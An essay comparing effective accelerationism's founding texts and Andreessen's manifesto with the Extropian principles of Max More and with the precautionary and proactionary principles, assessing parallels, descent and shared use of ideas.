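# Effective accelerationism and its precedents: extropianism, cyberlibertarianism and the Californian ideology

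## What effective accelerationism claims, and how to test for a precedent

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement of technologists and investors who want technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), to go as fast as possible. They trust markets and competition to steer it, and mostly distrust governments. The movement began on Twitter in 2022. Its followers oppose AI regulation, favour open-source models, and call their opponents "doomers" or "decels" (short for "decelerationists").

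Earlier movements had already said much of this. The Extropians, a Californian movement of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology), argued for boundless expansion and free markets from 1988. In the 1990s *Wired* writers described technology as a living force that governments could not hold back, and the cypherpunks, programmers who campaigned for strong encryption, set out to prove it. By 1995 two British critics, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, had named this mixture of ideas the "Californian ideology". Some of e/acc's ideas may well repeat those of the older movements, while others inherit from them or depart from them.

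### Origins

The movement's best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and posted as "Beff Jezos", a play on Jeff Bezos. In mid-2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* that he had felt watched at work and wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his rank. *Forbes* published his real name in December 2023. A second founder posts as bayeslord.

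They met in Twitter Spaces, Twitter's live audio rooms, where by bayeslord's account five or ten people, sometimes twenty, talked at three or four in the morning. The two founders described this in a public conversation in 2023, and the transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, is on diyhpl.us. The group bonded over mocking effective altruism (EA), the movement for doing the most good by evidence and calculation, and the AI safety work that EA supports. "We decided to troll them a bit," Verdon recalled, and a participant called Zesty supplied the parody name. Bayeslord also had a more serious motive, having read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as recommending global surveillance and world government.

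Verdon announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022 and later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". The movement still caught on among investors. *Tech Strikes Back*, in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, listed among the movement's sympathisers Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, president of the start-up school Y Combinator. Some sympathisers put "e/acc" in their online names.

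That signal takes little effort to send, and the 2023 conversation gives some idea of how much doctrine came with it. Andreessen, unsure whether he counted as a member, described his own creed to see if it fit. He said most accelerationists of the left or right want to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted speed because he wanted growth, and he thought society's main trouble since the 1970s had been stagnation. "Nailed it," said Verdon. Andreessen had said nothing in this creed about physics, posthuman minds or the nature of capitalism, although Verdon had by then written principles for the movement that covered all three.

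### The tenets

He had done so in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He says he wrote it with bayeslord during his last two weeks of holiday before founding Extropic, a company that designs energy-saving chips for AI. The piece is a page of bullet points. It starts with a claim about thermodynamics, that the universe favours matter that captures energy and uses it up, and then sets out five tenets.

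1. Civilisation is an adaptive system. Firms, states and other groups are "meta-organisms" made up of many agents, and civilisation is a larger organism made up of them.
2. Capitalism is a form of intelligence. Competition moves resources towards whichever group is useful to the whole, so the system finds and exploits opportunities that nobody planned for.
3. Competition works better than top-down control, and regulation that reduces variety slows adaptation.
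4. Intelligence need not stay in biological bodies. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and to reach the stars, minds will have to move to other material.
5. Civilisation should expand into space, because most of the usable energy lies there.

Verdon and bayeslord argue most fully for the third tenet. They say that planners work with models far too simple for the system they want to steer, and that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy. Total surveillance would not help, they argue, because the planners would still need models simple enough for a human to read. A hierarchy also fails badly when the people at its top are corrupt. Finally, they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's result that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members, and infer that suppressing variance suppresses progress.

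Fisher's theorem is about natural selection acting on inherited differences, so extending it to companies and laws is an analogy. In Fisher's population, an unfit variant dies out and the rest carry on. The theorem doesn't cover the case at the center of the dispute over AI, in which one variant's failure wipes out the whole population. The AI risk movement (the researchers, institutes and campaigners who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe) is worried about that case.

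Verdon and bayeslord present the fourth tenet as a break with transhumanism, which they call "awfully anthropocentric". They use "transhumanism" narrowly, to mean improving human beings while keeping them recognisably human, but many transhumanists wanted to go further than that.

The founders also describe a tendency in nature and then propose to follow it as the "will of the universe", but even a real tendency in matter does not establish what people should want. One reader replied underneath with a crude but fair parody, in which a doctor declines to treat a cancer patient because the universe wills her nutrients back into the ecosystem.

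### Andreessen's version

These ideas reached a much larger public on 16 October 2023, when Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. His argument is mainly economic. He says growth can come from population, natural resources or technology, and that technology is the only option left because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He thinks markets direct technology best because buyers and sellers have knowledge that never reaches a central planner, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He calls the market "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence", which repeats the second tenet of the *Notes* almost word for word. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropy at a ratio of fifty to one. The estimate covers only how gains are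 shared, so it cannot show whether a particular technology also does harm. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He also argues that AI could prevent deaths, and calls the deaths that result from holding it back a form of murder. He foresees a population of 50 billion or more, and his list of enemies includes central planning and "existential risk".

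Andreessen denies that any of this is utopian or political. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagreed on both counts. Meyer is right that the manifesto is political, since it names statism and socialism as enemies. Whether it is utopian is more arguable. Andreessen says that change happens at the margin and that people must be taken as they are, but he also wants intelligence and energy driven "to infinity".

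The two founding texts differ on humanity's place in the future. In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord are content for non-biological minds to inherit it. In his manifesto, Andreessen insists that the machinery of technology and markets "works for us", that people are the ultimate resource, and that we will always be technology's masters. An older writer who hoped to see humanity surpassed may therefore be a precedent for the *Notes* but not for the manifesto.

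### Verdon's position in 2026

Verdon told Hsu that he used to want pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is needed. In his view, because so little information reaches the top of a society, those at the top should exert only a little control, much as a central bank sets a single interest rate. For now, he still prefers no AI regulation.

He warned most about a wide gap in AI capability between one company or country and everyone else, which could end in a "singleton", a dominant AI with no rival. He proposes spreading the capability through open-source models and competing laboratories. The slogan "accelerate or die" means that people and societies that decline the technology will be outcompeted by those that adopt it.

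Hsu raised the obvious objection that people worried about catastrophe would accept as much variance as they could get, provided the risk of the very worst outcomes stayed low. Verdon answered that they can't have both, because breakthroughs come from the same extremes as disasters, and a system made too rigid will break when conditions change. His argument holds only if the extremes that produce breakthroughs can't be separated from those that produce disasters, and he supported that claim with a metaphor rather than evidence.

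He also said that Twitter's algorithm pushed every debate towards two poles, so he had deliberately taken the pole opposite to AI safety and played Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character". Some early e/acc statements were therefore made for effect, which matters when comparing a tweet from 2022 with an essay from 1990.

In November 2026 Verdon signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on the AI company Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in the AI risk movement, organised the statement. The other signatories included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had called in 2023 for a pause in training the largest models. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI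 company’*).

Verdon could have signed the text without changing his mind. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI after warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. The text reports this warning but does not endorse it, so a signatory could object to the concentration of power, as Verdon always had, while dismissing the idea that AI could escape.

### Acknowledged ancestors

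Soon after the manifesto came out, the economics blogger Noah Smith praised it in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* as "extropian enthusiasm". Andreessen gave his own account of its ancestry at the end of the manifesto, where he lists 56 "patron saints" in place of notes and citations. The list is alphabetical by first name, and the Twitter handles of Verdon and bayeslord come at the top only because they begin with a symbol.

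| Older current | On the list | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Extropians | None of the movement's leaders | Max More, its founder and chief theorist |
| *Wired* and its circle | Louis Rossetto, co-founder; Kevin Kelly, first executive editor; Stewart Brand of the *Whole Earth Catalog*; the technology writer George Gilder | John Perry Barlow, who declared cyberspace independent |
| Writers on the singularity | Ray Kurzweil | Vernor Vinge |
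| Cypherpunks | Nobody | Timothy May |
| Libertarians and free-market economists | Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises, Milton Friedman, David Friedman, Virginia Postrel | Murray Rothbard |
| Objectivists | John Galt, the hero of *Atlas Shrugged* | Ayn Rand, who invented him |

Andreessen claims descent from *Wired* and the free-market economists, but not from the Extropians or the cypherpunks. The manifesto shows what he took from some of the people he lists. For example, it uses Hayek's argument about knowledge and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Rossetto, Kelly, Brand, Gilder and Postrel appear only on the list, so it is unclear what he took from them. Being listed may not indicate much influence, since the list also includes Andy Warhol, apparently for a remark about Coca-Cola.

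A name's absence from the list is even weaker evidence. The list includes John Galt but not Ayn Rand, who created him, so a missing name does not prove that Andreessen had not read the author. More's absence shows only that the manifesto does not acknowledge him. The list is also the work of one investor, who drew it up more than a year after the movement began. The *Notes* credit far fewer people: four scientists (Jeremy England, Fisher, and Jarzynski and Crooks, after whom a theorem in thermodynamics is named), the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan for his idea of online "network states", and the British philosopher Nick Land for the view of capitalism as intelligence. They do not even credit Hayek, although the case against planning is recognisably his.

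### Three tests of precedent

"They said all this in the nineties" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A *parallel* exists when an older text makes the same claim, and comparing the two texts is enough to show it. Parallels are easy to find, though, because any two people who admire both markets and machines will agree about much, and they may have read the same economists.

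*Descent* is the stronger finding that people or citations carried the claim to e/acc. The evidence could be a footnote, an entry on a list of saints, or somebody who belonged to both movements. Descent is hard to establish for e/acc because the founders left historians little to trace. Bayeslord said in the diyhpl.us transcript that they were too busy to write long rebuttals and just put the principles out, and that being hard to pin down had left critics less to attack. Where no link turns up, the verdict has to be "not shown", since an idea can spread through conversation and leave no record.

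The remaining test is *same use*, meaning that the claim serves the same purpose for similar people. One person can use a sentence as a lament while someone else uses it to recruit supporters.

Land's idea of capitalism as an intelligence passes the tests of parallel and descent but fails the test of same use. The parallel is clear, and descent is about as certain as it ever gets, since the *Notes* credit him in a footnote and Andreessen borrows his phrase "techno-capital machine". In the 2023 conversation, Andreessen summarised Land as holding that the machine has goals of its own and that mankind has been enslaved to it, adding that he was no expert and that Land might no longer say so. He and the software entrepreneur Amjad Masad agreed that e/acc departed from Land by holding that the machine is "actually good". Land had offered the idea as a description of humanity losing control, but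 founders and investors took it as a reason to start a company.

Most of e/acc's precedents date from 1988 to 1996. Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, with its heroic industrialists, was published in 1957 and was already a libertarian classic when More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. That year May wrote his manifesto for crypto-anarchy, which forecast that encryption would put transactions beyond the reach of states. *Wired* first appeared in 1993, as did Vinge's essay on the singularity, a time when machine intelligence would make the future impossible to foresee. Kelly's *Out of Control*, which treated machines and economies as evolving organisms, followed in 1994. Barbrook and Cameron published their attack on the Californian ideology in 1995, and Barlow declared in 1996 that governments had no authority over cyberspace. In 2004 More proposed his proactionary principle, which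 defended the freedom to innovate against precautionary rules. Kurzweil brought the singularity to a mass readership in 2005, and Bitcoin gave the cypherpunks a working digital currency in 2009. E/acc began in 2022, Andreessen's manifesto appeared in 2023, and Verdon's signature appeared beside those of Soares and Tegmark in November 2026.

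## Extropy and the Extropian principles

A generation before e/acc, two graduate students in Los Angeles started the Extropian movement, which promoted endless growth, free markets and life beyond biology. One of them, Max More, revised its principles for more than a decade and dated each version, which allows a close comparison with the e/acc texts.

### A magazine, a mailing list and an institute

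More was originally Max O'Connor, a British student of philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. The Observer (1995) reported that he was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor for cryonic suspension, freezing the body at death in the hope that later medicine can revive it. He moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate and changed his name to More as a reminder "always to improve, never to be static" (quoted in Hughes, *The Politics of Transhumanism*, 2002). Hughes taught public policy and sympathised with transhumanism but thought the movement far too libertarian, so his history is both well informed and critical.

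In Los Angeles More met Tom Bell, who signed his articles T.O. Morrow. Bell coined the word "extropy" in 1988, and that summer the two men published 50 copies of the first issue of a magazine of that name. Goertzel, in *The Extropian Creed*, remembers the magazine as a wild mix of life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and alternative social systems. It had reached 17 issues by 1996, according to the index in Reboil's *Extropy*. The first issue listed libertarian politics among the magazine's subjects. In 1991 Bell wrote about "privately produced law", an idea from the anarchist economist David Friedman, and More contributed "Order Without Orderers".

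More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to the Institute, or in 1992, according to Hughes. An email list began in 1991, and the first of five conferences was held in 1994. Its keynote speaker, the roboticist Hans Moravec, explained how robots would inevitably supersede human beings. A *Wired* article by Ed Regis then made the group widely known. The group was also a subculture, with a logo of five arrows spiralling outwards and a handshake in which two people shot their linked hands towards the sky. Some members came to events dressed as space colonists, according to *The Subculture*, and others changed their names, as More and Morrow had.

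In the early years, at most a couple of hundred people did these things in person. The email lists drew thousands of subscribers over the decade, and Hughes says most self-described Extropians never met another one. In a poll in early 2002, more than 80 per cent of respondents were male and more than half were under 30.

Natasha Vita-More, the Institute's president and More's wife, announced its closure to the list on 3 May 2006. Her message, *ANNOUNCE* (Vita-More, 2006), presented the closure as the outcome of a strategic plan, and a letter on the Institute's website, *Support our future* (Extropy Institute, 2006), called the mission "essentially completed". The board wanted to turn to the proactionary principle, More's answer to precautionary rules. A former director gave a less triumphant account in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report*, which also mentioned "little financial support".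 *Chapter's End*, on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, said the announcement made official an end that had really come a few years before.

### What extropy means

Version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, January 1996) defined extropy as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth". Extropianism was the philosophy that sought to increase extropy.

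More defined extropy as a "measure" but gave no unit and no way of weighing the eight items against each other. The definition therefore can't show whether extropy has risen in a society that has grown more intelligent but less diverse. More also changed the list in later versions. *The Extropian Principles*, version 3.0 (More, 1998), defines extropy as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", omitting diversity. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) adds that extropy is not a real entity or force but "only a metaphor" for whatever contributes to human flourishing. The word sounds like a physics term because Bell formed it as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder, but it has always referred to a set of values.

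### The five principles of 1996

More's first principle was Boundless Expansion. Extropians sought more intelligence and wisdom, an unlimited lifespan, and an end to political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on what a person could become. More anticipated the objection that resources would run out. He argued that market prices lead people to conserve what is scarce, find substitutes and invent, so growth never needs to be restrained, and that space holds far more energy and material than the Earth. He added that people with very long lives would be less reckless.

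Self-Transformation applied the same ambition to the individual. The methods More recommended included meditation, accelerated learning and drugs that sharpen the mind, and he expected people to connect computers to their nervous systems soon after. He also asked for the freedom to take the risks of such experiments. Extropians would judge the dangers themselves, take responsibility for the outcome, and resist officials who tried to judge for them.

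Max More used the name of the third principle, Dynamic Optimism, for an attitude he distinguished from cheerfulness: an optimist expects problems to have solutions and therefore works on them. He pointed to the growing number of researchers and the accelerating pace of discovery, and noted that some Extropians foresaw a singularity.

Under the heading "Intelligent Technology", he described machines as an extension of human intellect and will. He wrote that people would evolve together with machines and finally merge with them in a "posthuman synthesis".

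The last principle was Spontaneous Order, which arises from many independent choices without a central plan. More's examples were biological evolution, ecosystems, brains and the free market, though he said a pure free market did not yet exist. He granted that planned order had its place, but he expected humanity to move beyond tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism and democracy towards a "polycentric system" in which independent agents shared power and coordinated their plans through economic exchange.

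### The 1996 text beside the e/acc *Notes*

Verdon and bayeslord made six claims in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that have a counterpart in More's text of 26 years earlier.

| Claim | Extropians, 1996 | E/acc, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth need never stop | "advancing without end" | "at grander and grander scales" |
| People should speed evolution up | "sustain and quicken this evolutionary process" | "help its acceleration" |
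| The future deserves confidence | "Forward! Upward! Outward!" | "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" |
| Experts cannot steer a society | its "endless complexity" defeats them | accurate control is "practically impossible" |
| Civilisation should move into space | it will "immensely enlarge the energy and resources" at hand | "most free energy lies outwards" |
| Minds should leave biology behind | "superior embodiments" | "non-biological substrates" |

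The two texts are closest on space, where they reach the same conclusion for the same reason, which is that the energy is there. They also agree about expert control, but for different reasons. More took his argument from Hayek and stressed that prices carry more information than any organisation could gather. Verdon and bayeslord argue like engineers that planners have crude models and poor measurements, and that the system they are trying to control is chaotic, so small errors grow. More's argument explains why markets work, while theirs mainly explains why planning fails, and it would count against a large company's planners as much as a government's.

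They also both treat evolution, minds and markets as examples of one process. More listed them together as spontaneous orders. In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord derive them all from a single principle of adaptation and conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, a step More did not take in 1996. Their politics are still similar to his. In a footnote, they imagine an archipelago of "network states", online communities with their own rules, competing for members until a few workable kinds of government emerge. This is close to More's polycentric system, and closer still to the "extropia" he described in 1998, an open framework in which groups could try any institutions they liked as long as people were free to leave.

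### Faith and caution

Four differences between extropianism and e/acc look large enough to undermine the comparison. One concerns faith. More wrote that "dynamic optimism and passive faith are incompatible," whereas Verdon and bayeslord define e/acc as "having faith" in a process.

More used "faith" to mean confidence that an outside force, "whether God, State, or extraterrestrials", will solve our problems. He objected that it makes people passive and dogmatic. E/acc is not passive, since its founders want people to build the technology, and Verdon started a company to do so. But the charge of dogmatism does apply, because they trust the process to produce good results. For example, some people fear that humanity might create "zombie" intelligences, highly capable but with no inner experience, which could then replace beings who do have it. In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord tell them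 not to worry, because zombies would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious minds. They give no evidence for this. Nobody knows whether consciousness helps a machine compete, and if it uses resources without helping, selection would remove it.

Although More's principle forbade passive faith, the Extropians too believed that history was moving in their direction. Hughes thought the singularity appealed to them partly because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action. When More wrote that humanity was "evolving away from" democracy towards a freer order, he was predicting the arrival of his own politics.

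More also qualified his support for caution. In 1996 he wrote, "We favor careful and cautious development of powerful technologies," but in the same sentence he refused to "stifle evolutionary advancement", and shortly afterwards he said that Extropians favour "surging ahead". Still, he kept the call for caution in 1998 and 2003. In 1998 he also wrote that Extropians did not pursue technological advance for its own sake, and that they steered "between complacence and recklessness". The *Notes* contain nothing like this. The only alternative to the free market that Verdon and bayeslord present there as a response to a new technology is "fear-mongering".

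The practical effect of this caution is harder to judge. Hughes followed the email lists and reported that members occasionally discussed catastrophic risks from new technologies, but generally dismissed them as easy to fix or worth accepting for the rewards. This is one critic's impression of an enormous archive. If he was right, Extropians in 2000 would have discussed danger in much the same way as e/acc supporters in 2023, although the Extropians' stated principles were more careful.

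### The person and the whole

More's principles and the *Notes* differ more deeply over individuals. More addressed his principles to a person who wants to live longer, think better and answer to nobody. He rejected coercion even "for the purported 'good of the whole'". His 1996 reading list includes Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and Stephen Covey's self-help book *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*. Individuals hardly appear in the *Notes*, where what counts is the growth of the "meta-organisms" they belong to. Verdon and bayeslord do not mention ageing, which More saw as the first thing to overcome.

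More based his case against safety regulators on self-experimentation, arguing that people who take an untested drug should weigh the risk themselves because they are the ones who will suffer. A laboratory that trains a dangerous AI system exposes everybody else to the result. More's argument does not justify doing so, and on a strict reading, his rule about taking responsibility for outcomes weighs against it. E/acc's case against AI regulation therefore has to rely on its claims about competition and adaptation, which concern the good of the whole.

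Some of the Extropians' contemporaries would have disputed the contrast. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, commenting on an editorial he had written for *SPIN* magazine, said that people who see everything as information come to treat the economy as the equal of a person. He warned that they could then be tempted to rank the economy higher because it contains people. He attributed this view to the Extropians, who he said "think outside of the human framework".

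This reading is unfair to More's principles, but it fits Moravec much better. Asked about the social effects of robots taking over, Moravec replied that what people did hardly mattered, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He was on the Institute's board at the time, according to Hughes, and his book *Mind Children* was among the first ten titles that More recommended. The movement therefore had room for someone who cared more about the future of intelligence than about the people living through it. More did not include that view in his principles, whereas Verdon and bayeslord based theirs on it.

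### Extropy and entropy

Extropianism and effective accelerationism seem to have opposite aims. Extropians want to increase extropy, while Verdon and bayeslord endorse the universe's tendency to turn free energy (energy available to do work) into entropy.

Physics allows a civilisation to gain in extropy while raising the total entropy around it. Giulio Prisco, a physicist by training and an Extropian since the 1990s, explains why in *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)* (2024). A gas released in one corner of a sealed box spreads until it fills the box, and after that nothing of interest happens. A living thing escapes this fate for a while because it is not sealed. It takes in usable energy, keeps itself in order and throws out waste, much as someone squeezing an orange keeps the juice and discards the rest. Order grows inside it while disorder grows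 faster outside.

Prisco also says that the more ordered such a system is, the faster it increases entropy, but this goes too far. A forest fire releases in an afternoon energy that the trees took decades to store. It increases entropy very quickly but leaves ash, with no gain in intelligence, vitality or anything else on More's list. How fast a system produces entropy is therefore a poor guide to whether it produces extropy, even if every thriving civilisation produces both.

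Verdon and bayeslord seem to have noticed something similar. In the *Notes*, they describe nature as turning free energy into entropy, but a few lines later they say e/acc aims to turn it into "utility". They never define utility or explain the change of word, but the change shows that, like More, they don't want disorder for its own sake.

They differ from More in the authority they give to nature, proposing to follow the "will of the universe". More had spent years arguing against that sort of deference. He called it absurd to accept a "natural" lifespan meekly, and in 1998 he questioned anyone who wanted human nature left alone to suit God's will or what people consider natural. He did write that humanity could take "nature's evolution to new peaks", but he thought the peaks were worth reaching for what people would find there.

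### "In contrast to transhumanism"

The Extropians had no loyalty to biological bodies, so Verdon and bayeslord are wrong about them when they say that e/acc lacks this loyalty "in contrast to transhumanism". The 1996 principles look forward to moving the personality out of the biological body, which More called "uploading". He described posthumans as self-programming and potentially immortal. In 1990 he had already defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that "seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition", and his list of the technologies involved included "artificial ultraintelligence". Verdon prefers to call himself a "post-humanist", but by More's definition anyone who works towards a posthuman condition on rational principles is a transhumanist.

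A narrower version of the contrast does hold up. When More wrote about leaving the body, he meant that he and his readers would leave theirs and go on living. His doctorate was on personal identity, and his text presents uploading as one of several ways of conquering death. Verdon and bayeslord want "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to pass to other material, but their argument doesn't require any particular person's consciousness to survive. They compare the new minds to a fork in the evolutionary tree. The old branch may well die out, and many people who would gladly be uploaded would object to that outcome.

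### From "Spontaneous Order" to "Open Society"

The 1996 principles were one stage in a long move away from anarchism. The first principle in version 2.01, from August 1992 and reprinted by the Lifeboat Foundation, still called for more "personal power". By 1996 More had replaced this with "effectiveness". The major change came in version 3.0, which replaced Spontaneous Order with Open Society and Self-Direction and added Rational Thinking as a seventh principle.

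More no longer wrote that humanity was leaving democracy behind. He now favoured the rule of law and accepted that an open society could contain "hierarchical, bureaucratic institutions" if people were free to leave them. In 1996 he had rejected "central control by self-proclaimed experts," but by 1998 he rejected only "coercive central control" by them. He refused to treat any economic structure as an ultimate end. "The demand for freedom without responsibility is an adolescent's demand for license," he wrote. In 2003 he softened the wording slightly further, opposing only "unnecessary" hierarchy and experts who were "insular" as well as self-proclaimed.

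Hughes attributes the change to outside pressure and More's own maturing. The critic Paulina Borsook had debated More on *Wired*'s website in 1996 and accused him of selfishness and elitism. Mark Dery mocked the Extropians in a book the next year. More people who were not libertarians joined the email lists, and European transhumanists, who were less keen on anarcho-capitalism, began to organise in 1999 and 2000. But Hughes dates version 3.0 to 2000, while More's text is copyrighted 1998. If 1998 is right, the Europeans organised too late to have caused the revision, and the earlier critics are more likely to have prompted it.

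Most members did not follow their founder. In the 2002 poll, 56 per cent described themselves as libertarian or as anarchists who favoured self-government, and another 15 per cent chose other outlooks, most of which favoured a minimal state. When the Institute closed, *Extropy institute closing doors* (2006), a History News Network blog post, still mourned it as one of the most intriguing "libertarian organizations".

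The politics of e/acc in 2022 were closer to those of the Extropians in 1996 than to More's 2003 version of the principles. Verdon later accepted a little top-down control, a smaller shift in the same direction as More's.

### Two old Extropians judge e/acc

More published his own assessment of e/acc on 29 October 2024, in an essay on the blog of Biostasis Technologies, a group concerned with cryonics. Four days later he summarised it for subscribers to his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, and the same summary appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Should You Take Experimental Life Extension Drugs?*. He traced e/acc to "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and to several writers on the singularity. He found the founders' essays hard to distil, so he set out the basics himself before surveying the many other kinds of accelerationism.

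More made two main criticisms of e/acc. He said that it made errors in contrasting itself with transhumanism, and he rejected its instruction to follow the will of the universe. Both criticisms are consistent with what he had been writing since the 1990s. He still concluded that e/acc was "more right than wrong", and proposed his own variety, "long/acc", which would focus on extending lives. His proposal restored to accelerationism the individual's interest in not dying, which Verdon and bayeslord had left out.

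Prisco, who is president of the Italian Transhumanist Association and once ran the World Transhumanist Association, was warmer toward e/acc. Soon after *Forbes* identified Verdon, he wrote in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023) that extropy had set his mind on fire in the 1990s and that e/acc now gave him "similar vibes". He thought that e/acc, although mostly about AI for the moment, was really about everything the Extropians used to discuss on their lists, from nanotechnology to uploading. He had looked for a reason not to call himself an e/acc and found none.

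By 2024 he had come to dislike the engine of history that e/acc had taken from Nick Land, which he called an engine "of metal and fire", indifferent to people's hopes and sufferings. He still considered e/acc "a version of extropianism adapted to this decade" and still wanted AI developed at full speed, but he wanted an e/acc "with a human face".

Prisco argued that human beings are part of the universe, so their will is part of its will, and the universe can't be wholly indifferent to them. This is a kind thought, but it means that "follow the will of the universe" no longer recommends any course of action, since the wish to slow AI down would also be part of that will. Prisco did not draw this conclusion. He put humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty" before other things and expected superintelligent machines to control us, though he hoped that they would take us with them to the stars.

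More and Prisco, veterans of the same mailing list, agree that e/acc resembles their old movement but disagree about its central idea, the will of the universe. More considers the idea a mistake, while Prisco accepts it and asks for mercy. They have also swapped positions on the pace of progress. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco recalls that he used to find the Extropians' timetables unrealistic but has since changed his mind because of AI. More has become more cautious and doubts that current language model designs will lead to superintelligence or soon cure ageing.

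### The evidence of descent

When More speaks of "roots" he is claiming descent, and he has an interest in doing so because it makes him the ancestor of a fashionable movement. Resemblance alone cannot support the claim, since admirers of the same half-dozen books could have arrived at similar creeds without reading each other. More's book list for version 3.0 included Hayek, David Friedman and Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, and all three men are among Andreessen's "patron saints". It also included Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource*, and Andreessen's manifesto calls people the ultimate resource.

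Extropianism and e/acc may even share a source in physics. The Extropian reading list of 1996 includes *Order Out of Chaos*, by Ilya Prigogine and Isabelle Stengers. Prigogine helped develop the thermodynamics of systems far from equilibrium, the field in which Jeremy England, whom Verdon and bayeslord cite, later worked. The Extropians had access to the ideas behind e/acc's cosmology, but More did not base his principles on them.

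The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, is the most suggestive clue. More defined "extropic" in 2003 as describing actions or outcomes that embody or further extropy, and he uses the word in the title of his newsletter. Verdon had written about posthuman minds and life's struggle with entropy, so he had very likely come across it. However, the company makes hardware that exploits thermodynamics, and an engineer looking for the opposite of "entropic" could have made up the name independently, as Bell made up "extropy". Even if Verdon borrowed the word knowingly, he may not have borrowed the ideas behind it. In the *Notes*, he and bayeslord mention neither extropy nor More, and they describe transhumanism in a way that someone who had read the 1996 principles would be unlikely to choose.

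People who belonged to both movements would be better evidence, and Prisco is one. But he came to e/acc more than a year after its founders had written their principles, so he recognised the ideas rather than supplied them. The evidence therefore does not show that e/acc descends from extropianism, though the company's name is a reason to keep looking.

The two movements also used their ideas somewhat differently. For most of its life Extropianism was a philosophy for living, and its followers applied it to their own bodies and careers. E/acc began as a taunt aimed at effective altruists and became a slogan for investors and founders. Near its end Extropianism became more like e/acc, as an Extropian began organising against people who wanted to restrain artificial intelligence. In 2001, two decades before e/acc, Vita-More announced a Progress Action Coalition to fight "neo-Luddites", in which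 it included Greenpeace, the Green party and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about new technologies. According to Hughes, the group was still getting started in 2002, and he doubted that mainstream companies would back something with the reputation of a "kooky cult".

Some of the Extropians' best-documented heirs are opponents of e/acc. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More listed what had come out of his movement and named Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as participants. Bostrom wrote the paper on the vulnerable world that alarmed bayeslord. Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is the best-known of those e/acc calls doomers. Both belonged to the Extropian movement, and no one has shown that Verdon did.

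## The proactionary principle against the precautionary principle

By 2001 the Extropians were organising against people who wanted to restrain technology. Their opponents could invoke the precautionary principle, which had support in international agreements. It holds that uncertain but serious harm can justify restricting an activity before anyone proves the harm. Max More replied in 2004 with the proactionary principle, which protects the freedom to innovate and considers the harm restrictions cause as well as the harm technologies cause. E/acc reaches much the same conclusion about regulation but mostly leaves out the duties More attached to his principle.

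### A weak form and a strong form

Governments agreed on the weak form of the precautionary principle at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), they declared that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against them. The principle does not require anyone to prove that anything is safe.

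The strong form of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. It published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants thought that risk assessment gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the hard task of proving what had harmed them. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They dropped the Rio Declaration's conditions that the damage be serious and the measures cost-effective, and they moved the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of the activity.

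The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, adopted its own version of the principle in *Precautionary Principle* (2001). Its board borrowed the Rio Declaration's sentence about scientific certainty but left out the word "cost-effective", and it asked proponents to prove an activity's "harmlessness". Nobody can prove that even riding a bicycle is harmless, so an official who took the wording literally could forbid almost anything.

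### The Vital Progress Summit

The Extropy Institute's immediate quarrel in 2004 was with the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush had created in 2001 and Leon Kass chaired. The council's *Beyond Therapy* (2003) examined what might happen if healthy people used biotechnology to choose their children's sex, build muscle, slow ageing, dull painful memories or brighten their moods. Kass told Bush that people want longer lives, but not if it means living "carelessly or shallowly".

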